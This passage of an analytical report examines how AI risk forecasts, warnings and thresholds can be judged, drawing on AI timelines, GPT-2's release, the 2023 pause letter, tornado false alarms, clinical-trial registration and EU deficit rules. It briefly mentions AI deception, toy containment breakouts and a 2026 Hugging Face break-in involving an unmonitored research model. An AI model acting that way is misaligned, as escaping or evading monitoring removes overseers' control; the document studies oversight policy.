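Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They all now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather use it without any human researchers than employ the best human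 researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the true speedup was near the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution was small and the scenario is still ahead of reality. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why their model had been so wrong. Their earlier forecasts still let readers judge how large the surprise was.

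### Whether people changed their view of the risk

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. A good record on questions about things like benchmarks therefore doesn't help much in deciding whose view of the risk to trust.

The scores also don't show whether the surprises changed anyone's mind. Superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and it happened. Some of them may have become more worried, while others may have decided that olympiad problems were a poor sign of danger, as people did with chess. To tell whether those conclusions were honest or just convenient, the institute would need to know what the forecasters thought such a result would mean before it happened. A useful entry would have been "if AI wins gold before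 2026, I will double my estimate of the risk", for example.

LEAP may provide better evidence because it can question the same people repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time LEAP repeated a question from its opening round, about a year later. Comparing the answers can reveal a change of mind that panel members would misremember, but it can't show what caused the change unless they also said in advance what would change their minds.

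The AI Futures Project is the clearest case of people acting on a surprise. Its November update called for an urgent industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. But its authors were already among the people most worried about AI, and they had not said beforehand that a 1.7-fold speedup would lead them to call for a pause. It would be more telling if a skeptic had named a condition in advance, seen it met and changed position.

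### Promises imagined for 2020

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes making up for the missing records by acting as if people had written commitments some years ago and carrying out whatever those would have required. Its hypothetical triggers for 2020 include apparent deception, a model breaking out of containment in a toy example, and a model showing "some degree of agentic capabilities". Responding to the objection that models may not really have done all this, the paper argues that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it definitely is. The pause would last until AI safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and developers had put them in place.

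One objection is that nobody can now recover what they would have promised in 2020. Fischhoff and Beyth's study supports this, because students who had made no predictions were biased when they reconstructed what they would have predicted. The study concerned probabilities, not promises, but people who imagine an old promise face a similar difficulty because they know which capabilities appeared, and those come to mind first as triggers. A list of triggers that have nearly all happened is therefore suspect.

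However, hindsight could also make an imagined promise too weak. People looking back from 2026 know that the first toy escapes did no visible damage, so they may feel sure that they would never have wanted a pause over them, when in 2020 they might well have. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust both the proposal's list and anyone who insists that the list is absurd.

A reconstruction can be tested by mixing capabilities that have appeared with others that haven't, and asking people which would have justified a pause. If they mostly pick the ones that have appeared, hindsight has probably shaped their answers. Documents that people wrote at the time are a better check. Karnofsky's 2024 criteria, for instance, would rule out "some degree of agentic capabilities" as a trigger, because the phrase describes no route to a catastrophe and gives testers nothing to measure. But Karnofsky was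 writing after two years of chatbots, so his sense of what was alarming may already have shifted.

The proposal works better as an exercise than as a rule. A company that rereads its 2023 policy and asks how the people who wrote it would have judged the current models will learn something, without having to invent promises. Stopping the industry because of an imagined promise is much harder to justify, particularly if the pause would end only once safety researchers agreed, which they might never do.

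### What makes a record usable

A record needs a date to prove it came before the event, a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, a named judge to apply the rule, and a response that someone has promised to make. Most of the records above lack at least one of these.

| Record | Written | What settles it | Judge | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecast on the mathematical olympiad | 2022 | A gold-medal performance by AI | The organizers | None |
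| Tournament forecast on AGI | 2022 | Whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | Bostrom | None |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Dated figures and descriptions | Its authors, so far | None |
| Karnofsky's tripwires | December 2024 | Very demanding tests | Nobody named | Strong safeguards, with delay if necessary |
| *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* | After the events | Loose descriptions | AI safety researchers in general | A pause |

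The forecasts have clear rules but oblige nobody to act, while the tripwires and the imagined promises call for action but leave open who decides. British government guidance, which Pistillo quotes, offers a good standard for the rule: "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met the threshold. The olympiad question meets this standard easily, but the loose descriptions in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* do not.

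Naming a judge in advance settles some disputes, but the judge's standard can still change. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%, but Bostrom's idea of AGI could change before then. LEAP has a similar weakness in a question that describes slow, moderate and rapid progress and asks what share of the panel will say in 2030 that each description fits best. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out that it had misdescribed what these answers meant, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Even with the correct description, the judges in 2030 will have seen five more years of AI progress, and may consider moderate what the panel called rapid in 2025.

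A forecast could be more useful to a developer if it were tied to a planned response. OpenAI went 16 months without writing a standard for Critical models, because no rule obliged it to have one by a set date. A company could promise to publish a draft once an outside panel saw a 10% chance of a model reaching the threshold within two years. If no model reached it that soon, the company would only have written a document too early. The promise should not wait for the panel's median date, because LEAP's forecasts for mathematics lagged far behind events.

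## GPT-2, the 2023 pause letter and warnings followed by no visible disaster

A warning is harder to score than a forecast with a number and a date, because something can be dangerous and still do no harm for years. In 2019 OpenAI warned about its own language model, GPT-2, and in 2023 thousands of people signed a letter warning about systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI later released GPT-2 in full, several companies built the more powerful systems, and no obvious disaster followed. Whether this discredits the warnings depends first on what they predicted.

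### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It could imagine people using them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing.

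OpenAI didn't predict that any of this would happen by a certain date, and it mentioned no catastrophe. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, so it expected only to limit who did so at first and to give people more time for discussion. It also reported that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to write a good passage and sometimes described fires burning under water.

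Journalists turned this into a story about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* complained at the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) describes a largely negative reaction from researchers, including accusations that OpenAI wanted media attention.

OpenAI then released the model in four steps.

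| 2019 | Parameters released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about several kinds of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

In August OpenAI cited Cornell University research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. By November, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May one. OpenAI wrote that the small increase over the August model made it more inclined to release the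 full one. The increase looked small because OpenAI compared the full model with the most recent one, and it was more than four times as large when measured from the May model.

The finding about misuse was also limited. OpenAI had not yet released the full model when it looked for misuse, although other developers had released larger ones since August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no cases of it, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

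*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used the nine months for some of this. Four research organizations studied the unreleased model, and OpenAI published a program for detecting its text. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that the release deserved so much fanfare, while OpenAI's Jack Clark defended it as a way to set a precedent.

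Critics still bring up the episode. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a 2026 attack on Anthropic's publicity, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later moved to Anthropic. He accuses them of repeating the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares this criticism to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, with the added charge that the company is trying to sell shares.

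A company's commercial motive is a good reason to want outside evidence for its warnings. But a staged release is supposed to end in a release, so eventually publishing GPT-2 doesn't show that OpenAI's concern was insincere. OpenAI said that misuse was possible, waited, and reported that it had found little, so its warning wasn't a failed prediction.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the labs did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

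The signatories wrote that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". They put their most alarming ideas as questions, such as whether people should automate all jobs, develop minds that might eventually replace humans, or let machines flood them with propaganda. They gave no date or probability for any of these, and the six months they mentioned was only the minimum length of the pause they asked for.

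Even early reports made the letter's request sound broader than it was. Fortune (2023), which listed Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among more than 1,100 early signatories, described a moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems". The letter says that it does not mean a pause on AI development in general. Under its proposal, companies could have kept improving and selling models up to GPT-4's level.

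No pause followed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter made governments treat AI as more urgent, but companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. The letter contained no test for "more powerful", so nobody can say exactly when a developer first passed GPT-4. METR's time horizons show that developers have passed it since.

The 2023 letter asked for precautions, and a precaution can be reasonable even if nothing goes wrong without it. People who remember it as a prediction of imminent disaster will conclude that it failed. The letter is still a slightly better test of the danger than GPT-2 was, because the pause never happened and so can't explain the lack of a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was, however, a minor case of the loss of control that the signatories had worried about.

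### Four reasons for an uneventful crossing

When a threshold is crossed and no visible harm follows, the simplest explanation is that there was no danger. This is plausible for GPT-2, whose output was clumsy enough that a spammer might have done as well with a template.

Safeguards may also have prevented the harm. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it did not know whether the model needed them. If nobody used that model to make a weapon, that could be because the safeguards stopped someone or because there was nobody to stop. OpenAI's main safeguard for GPT-2 was to withhold the full model. That cannot explain a lack of harm after November 2019, when anyone could download it.

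Some harm takes years to appear. Publishing GPT-2 may have helped other developers build stronger models that were much better at deception, and few people would trace a later fraud back to a decision in 2019. The job losses that concerned the pause letter's signatories would also happen gradually.

Finally, harm may occur without anyone noticing. OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose the model wrote 1% of the posts on a website, and the program also wrongly flagged 5% of the posts people wrote. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. People would have written more than four-fifths of the flagged posts, so an investigator could easily overlook a real campaign.

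A developer needs to know which explanation is right before it changes its rules. If there was no danger, it can raise the threshold. If the safeguards worked, removing them because nothing happened would be a serious mistake.

### What ten quiet crossings can show

Suppose that each crossing carries the same chance of disaster, *p*, and that the crossings are independent. The chance that *n* crossings all pass quietly is then:

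P(no disaster) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each crossing carries a 2% risk of disaster, the probability of ten crossings without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. That makes it the likely result, even though the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. At a 30% risk per crossing, the probability of ten without a disaster falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

| Risk per crossing | Chance of ten quiet crossings | Quiet crossings needed before such a record would be less than 5% likely |
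|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |

Someone who initially thought a 30% and a 2% risk of disaster at each crossing equally likely should be about 97% confident of the lower risk after ten crossings without a disaster. But someone initially undecided between a 2% risk and no risk should still give the 2% risk a probability of 45% after the same ten crossings. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that each new model would probably bring disaster, but only weak evidence against a small chance of something terrible.

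Safeguards, delay and poor detection make the record less informative. The next table starts with a model that would cause serious harm 30% of the time without safeguards.

| Situation | Chance of ten crossings that look quiet |
|---|---|
| All harm appears at once and somebody notices it | 3% |
| Half of all harm goes unnoticed | 20% |
| Only four of the ten crossings happened long enough ago for harm to appear | 24% |
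| Safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the harm | 74% |

When safeguards are good, the absence of visible disasters is mostly evidence about the risk that remains with them in place, and much weaker evidence about what would happen without them.

The assumption of equal risk is doubtful too. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, while GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser. Treating their releases as equally risky makes the early years without a visible disaster look more reassuring than they are. Crossings are also not completely independent, since one mistaken belief about how models behave could lead people to misjudge the risk of many releases, in either direction.

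### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

The evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes mainly from research on tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service tracks its false alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings after which no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The ratio has been about three in four, so researchers have many false alarms to study.

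*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado), while allowing for other influences on casualties. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held for several ways of drawing the areas and choosing the periods. But casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so it is an inference that false alarms made people less likely to respond.

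For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 storms or warnings, usually within a few weeks. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. On the study's figures, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter. Only 11% of the households contacted took part, and the researchers urged caution.

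Yet most of these people thought false alarms were rare, and their own estimates of the ratio did not predict what they did. They may have learned from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected both the ratio and people's behavior.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found nearly the opposite in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. 58% said a future false alarm would make them more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess the warnings. They concluded that concern about complacency "may be overblown".

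Their surveys may have missed a real effect. The average false alarm ratio in these counties was about 87%, and nearly a third of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. If almost everyone has heard mostly false alarms, few people have received more accurate warnings and can serve as a comparison. People may also overestimate how well they would respond to a future alarm.

Trust may be part of the explanation. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. These errors included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so an agency can't protect its reputation simply by warning less often.

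Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that sometimes turned out to be a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry wolf effect was significant but moderate. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. People followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

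Repeated false alarms from a single system can have a stronger effect. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site, waited, and found that "nobody's coming up".

These studies make it plausible that false alarms moderately reduce people's response to later warnings, but they don't show that a few false alarms will make people stop listening. The numbers also don't transfer to AI. A family sheltering from a tornado may lose only half an hour and soon finds out whether one came, while an AI company that pauses may lose months and customers and may never learn whether the model was dangerous. There have also been far fewer AI warnings than tornado warnings, so people have less experience to judge their accuracy by.

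Ripberger and colleagues' finding about trust is probably the one that best applies to AI warnings. But an AI company that warns about its model is also advertising the model's power, whereas the Weather Service has no product to promote when it warns of a tornado. False alarms might therefore harm a company's credibility more than a forecaster's. They might also harm the credibility of people who didn't raise them, if the public doesn't distinguish between sources of AI warnings.

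### Models just below the threshold

A threshold can cause the opposite mistake if people treat a model just below it as safe. This is a form of anchoring, in which one prominent number influences a judgment too much. A policy that requires strong safeguards at a score of 50 and none at 49 encourages this mistake, even though models with those scores are almost equally dangerous and the test cannot reliably tell them apart.

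Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of one of Anthropic's thresholds by little more than one software problem out of 45. Testing it on a different 45 problems of the same kind could easily have changed the score by as many as three problems, so the model's ability could have been on either side of the threshold.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who review AI models become less careful just below a threshold. The nearest evidence again concerns tornadoes. An ordinary warning map shows a boundary without probabilities, so someone just outside it may feel safe. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared this boundary with five ways of showing probabilities. People who saw probabilities better understood how likely a tornado was and trusted the warning more, but color-coded versions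 caused several misunderstandings. In 2015, when research on such maps was still scarce, McPherson, Thomas and Klockow's *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118* studied how map design affects people's sense of risk.

The evidence from companies is mixed. Anchoring might explain why OpenAI was not monitoring the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI said it had underestimated the model. Anthropic published its argument about sabotage even though it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold for automated research.

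Researchers could test for anchoring by giving two groups of reviewers the same results but different thresholds, one just above the model's score and the other just below. If the groups recommended very different safeguards, the position of the threshold would probably be the cause. The reviewers would have to be free to recommend whatever they thought best, since a rule tying safeguards to the threshold would produce the same difference by itself.

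### Early and late thresholds

A developer worried about models just below its threshold can lower the threshold, but this will cause more false alarms. Brooks and Correia explain this tradeoff with signal detection theory in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018). A forecaster issues a warning when the evidence for a tornado is strong enough. Dangerous storms usually produce stronger evidence than harmless ones, but some harmless storms produce stronger evidence than some dangerous ones. Requiring stronger evidence therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, unless the forecaster also gets better at telling the storms apart.

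The Weather Service made this tradeoff after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 and people called for fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%. Brooks and Correia found no change in forecasters' underlying skill. Forecasters had apparently begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning. Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, which limited the harm.

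A made-up example shows what an AI developer has to weigh. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous.

| | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 5 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 5 |
| Safe models flagged by mistake | 40 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 82% | 50% |

The early threshold prevents four misses but causes 35 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss costs more than about nine times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs $10 billion, the smaller of the two amounts in Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires, the early threshold is better as long as each false alarm costs less than about $1.1 billion.

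The result changes if developers ignore a third of early alarms because most are false, without knowing which are real. They would then respond to only six of the nine dangerous models and about 27 of the 40 safe ones. The early threshold would still prevent one more disaster than the late one, but a miss would have to be about 22 times as bad as a false alarm to justify choosing the early threshold. Ignoring even a moderate share of alarms can therefore weaken the case for the early threshold considerably, though it doesn't necessarily make the late one better.

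Better tests would ease the trade-off by reducing both kinds of error. Instead, AI developers have often been losing useful tests, as models saturate the ones that used to separate safe models from dangerous ones. A fixed threshold can also go from triggering early to triggering late without anyone changing it, as limits on training compute do when training methods improve.

A developer can also make early alarms less disruptive by responding to an early threshold with more testing and tighter monitoring, and saving a halt for a later one. OpenAI's High and Critical levels roughly follow this pattern. A false alarm at the early threshold would then take weeks of staff time, which a company can spare many times over, and people would have less reason to resent it.

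Publishing a probability would also help, judging by LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment. A company could say that it estimated a 10% chance that a model had crossed a threshold, instead of saying only that the model was below it. This would make it harder to mistake "probably not" for "safe", an easy mistake to make, as METR's objection to Anthropic's staff survey showed. The company's policy would still have to specify how high the probability could go before the safeguards became compulsory.

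## Registered clinical trials and European deficit limits as tests of precommitment

AI developers have reached only a handful of their own thresholds, too few to show how often such commitments hold. Medical researchers and European governments have a much longer record. Medical researchers are now supposed to state publicly, before a trial begins, how they will judge its result. EU governments have promised since the 1990s to keep their budget deficits within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Outsiders have compared both kinds of promises with what the researchers and governments did.

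### Choosing the measure before the results

A clinical trial compares patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't. Researchers often measure a dozen or more things, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths. The primary outcome is the measure they choose in advance to judge the treatment, and the rest are secondary outcomes. If they chose after seeing the results, they could pick whichever measure looked good. Even with a useless treatment, each measure has a 5% chance of showing a "statistically significant" difference by luck. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

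The exact definition of an outcome matters too. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition the treatment appeared to cut the odds of bleeding by 77%, and under another by 6%. Researchers who wanted a success could have picked a flattering definition, though the reanalysis didn't show that the original researchers had done so.

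To prevent this, researchers enter a trial's outcomes in a public, dated register before they enroll the first patient. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for publishing a trial. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, the published article must also report every outcome set in advance. Researchers may change an outcome for a good reason, but the article must explain the change.

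### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. None of the trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, but all of the later ones were.

| Effect on the primary outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published in 2000 or later |
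|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterward, nearly half of the 25 trials might have counted as successes, not far below the earlier rate.

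However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some rival explanations. Later trials used placebos about as often as earlier ones, so new treatments were not being tested against stronger alternatives. Nearly all trials of this size are published, so a preference among journals for positive results explains little of the decline. But routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. There were also no unregistered trials from the later years for comparison. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they cannot say registration caused the decline.

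Deaths from any cause provide a partial check, because death is hard to redefine. When Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials, they found no effect on total deaths in either period. This fits the idea that treatments had not become worse, only harder to present as successes. The support is weak because many of the early trials were too small to detect a change in deaths.

### Five journals and 58 correction letters

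Registration helps only if researchers then report what they registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had set before starting. If an article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT.

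The researchers had set 97 primary outcomes and reported 76% of them correctly. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome. The articles omitted 367 of 818 secondary outcomes and included 365 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials that had discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
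|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. Its editors replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They added that any interested reader could compare an article with the register, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every outcome, yet their articles included outcomes that had not been specified in advance.

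The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that a trial's original plan can be wrong and that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT doesn't forbid changes, and across all five journals the articles identified only 14% of new outcomes as new. The *Annals* editors also considered register entries vague or outdated and preferred to check articles against a trial's full plan, its protocol. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol, so an outsider could not have checked them that way.

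In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analyzed replies from 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. Some argued that it was enough to settle the outcomes before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of picking favorable results, but readers can't assess it if the article doesn't mention the change. Others said trials were hard work, or that the discrepancies did not affect the main conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all the replies, though they were judging criticism of their own work.

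The 58 letters led to one formal correction of a trial report, in the *BMJ*. *Annals* also corrected a statement about access to a protocol and began requiring researchers to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

### Edits that only the register's history shows

Such discrepancies are also common outside these five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Of the studies with a discrepancy, only 4% to 19% disclosed one. About half to two-thirds of the discrepancies favored a statistically significant result, so many of the others may have been careless or honest changes. Prieto and colleagues also estimate about one-third, but they did not search the literature systematically.

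In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) looked at old versions of register entries as well as current ones. In a random sample of 292 trials from German university hospitals, 55% had a change to a primary outcome at some point, and 23% had a major one, such as dropping or replacing the outcome. Only two of the 161 articles on trials with changes mentioned them. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an article matched its register entry, so these percentages are approximate.

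In 14% of the trials, the article matched the latest register entry only because the researchers had edited the entry after the trial began. A reviewer who checked only the latest entry would have missed the edit, and someone who reads only the current version of a company's safety framework can miss changes in the same way.

*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* identified 51 trials with substantive changes to their registered outcomes. Researchers recorded the change after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome in 31 trials, and after publication in another 19. In 46 of the 51, they did not disclose the change in either the register or the article. They may have decided on some changes before recording them, but an outsider cannot rule out that they had already seen the results.

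### Giving reviewers the register

Journals could check the register before they publish an article. Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this at 13 journals in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. At different times, in random order, the journals started sending reviewers a sheet showing when researchers had registered a trial and the primary outcome they had chosen. Among published articles, 40% of those reviewed with the sheet had a primary outcome that matched a clear, advance registration, compared with 38% of those reviewed without it. The experiment included only 173 published articles and could have missed a moderate effect, but Jones and colleagues concluded that journals need other approaches.

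The sheet gave reviewers information but didn't add to their duties. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a pilot at two journals in which specially assigned reviewers looked only for undisclosed discrepancies. They checked 21 manuscripts, and the authors addressed most of their comments. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that this review made the published articles more accurate. It does suggest that authors will respond when someone is assigned to ask about discrepancies before the journal accepts their article.

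### The 3% limit and the ministers who enforce it

The EU's deficit limit is far simpler to check than a trial's outcomes. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, a government's deficit, the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue in a year, should not exceed 3% of GDP. Its debt should not exceed 60% of GDP, or should be falling toward that level. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out how to enforce these limits. If a country exceeds the deficit limit, the European Commission can recommend an excessive deficit procedure, in which the EU's finance ministers set a deadline for the country to reduce its deficit. A euro country that fails to act can face a fine. The ministers are judging one another's governments, and any of them might need leniency later.

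In November 2003, France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area, were over the deficit limit. The Commission recommended moving to the next, stricter stage of the procedure. The ministers did not give this enough votes to pass and instead put the procedures on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004 but did not require the ministers to adopt the stricter measures. In 2005 the governments amended the pact to allow longer deadlines and give more weight to a country's circumstances.

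After the euro area's debt crisis, a 2011 reform made fines harder to block. A fine that the Commission recommended would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. In 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, but the Commission then recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed. Fining a government for a large deficit is also awkward because the fine increases the deficit.

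The 2011 reform also added an escape clause for severe economic downturns. The EU activated it in 2020 because of the pandemic and kept it in force through 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought new costs. In May 2023, 16 of the 27 member states were technically in breach of the pact's criteria, but the EU opened no new procedures. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that governments elsewhere also extended escape clauses after the initial shock passed. The West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended its rules in April 2020 and had not formally reinstated them five years later.

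EU governments overhauled the pact again in 2024, giving each country its own path for public spending. The 3% limit has stayed the same through all these reforms, but governments have repeatedly changed what happens to a country that exceeds it.

### How often governments comply

Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, tracked compliance with the pact's four main rules, on deficits, debt, spending and the structural balance (the budget balance after allowing for booms and recessions). They ignored the exceptions that the law allows and checked only whether each country's figures were within the limits. Governments complied in just over half of cases, averaged over countries, rules and the years from 1998 to 2019. Some countries consistently did much better than others. Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026) reported that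 11 member states had deficits above 3% of GDP in 2025.

Legal compliance is harder to establish because, as VoxEU explains, the rules leave so much discretion that judging it takes a great deal of political judgment. A country can therefore be over the limit for years without anyone officially finding it in breach. Outsiders can still see from the numerical record that the country is over the limit, even when ministers have decided to excuse it.

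But a numerical record of compliance also depends on the current rules. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, which extends this work, changed its definition of the debt rule in 2025 to follow the reformed pact. Until 2024, a country with debt above 60% of GDP had to reduce the excess by a twentieth a year, averaged over three years. Now it has to cut its debt-to-GDP ratio by one percentage point a year if that ratio is above 90%, or by half a point if it is between 60% and 90%.

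| Debt (% of GDP) | Yearly cut under the old rule | Yearly cut under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| 70 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 146 (Greece in 2025) | 4.3 points | 1 point |

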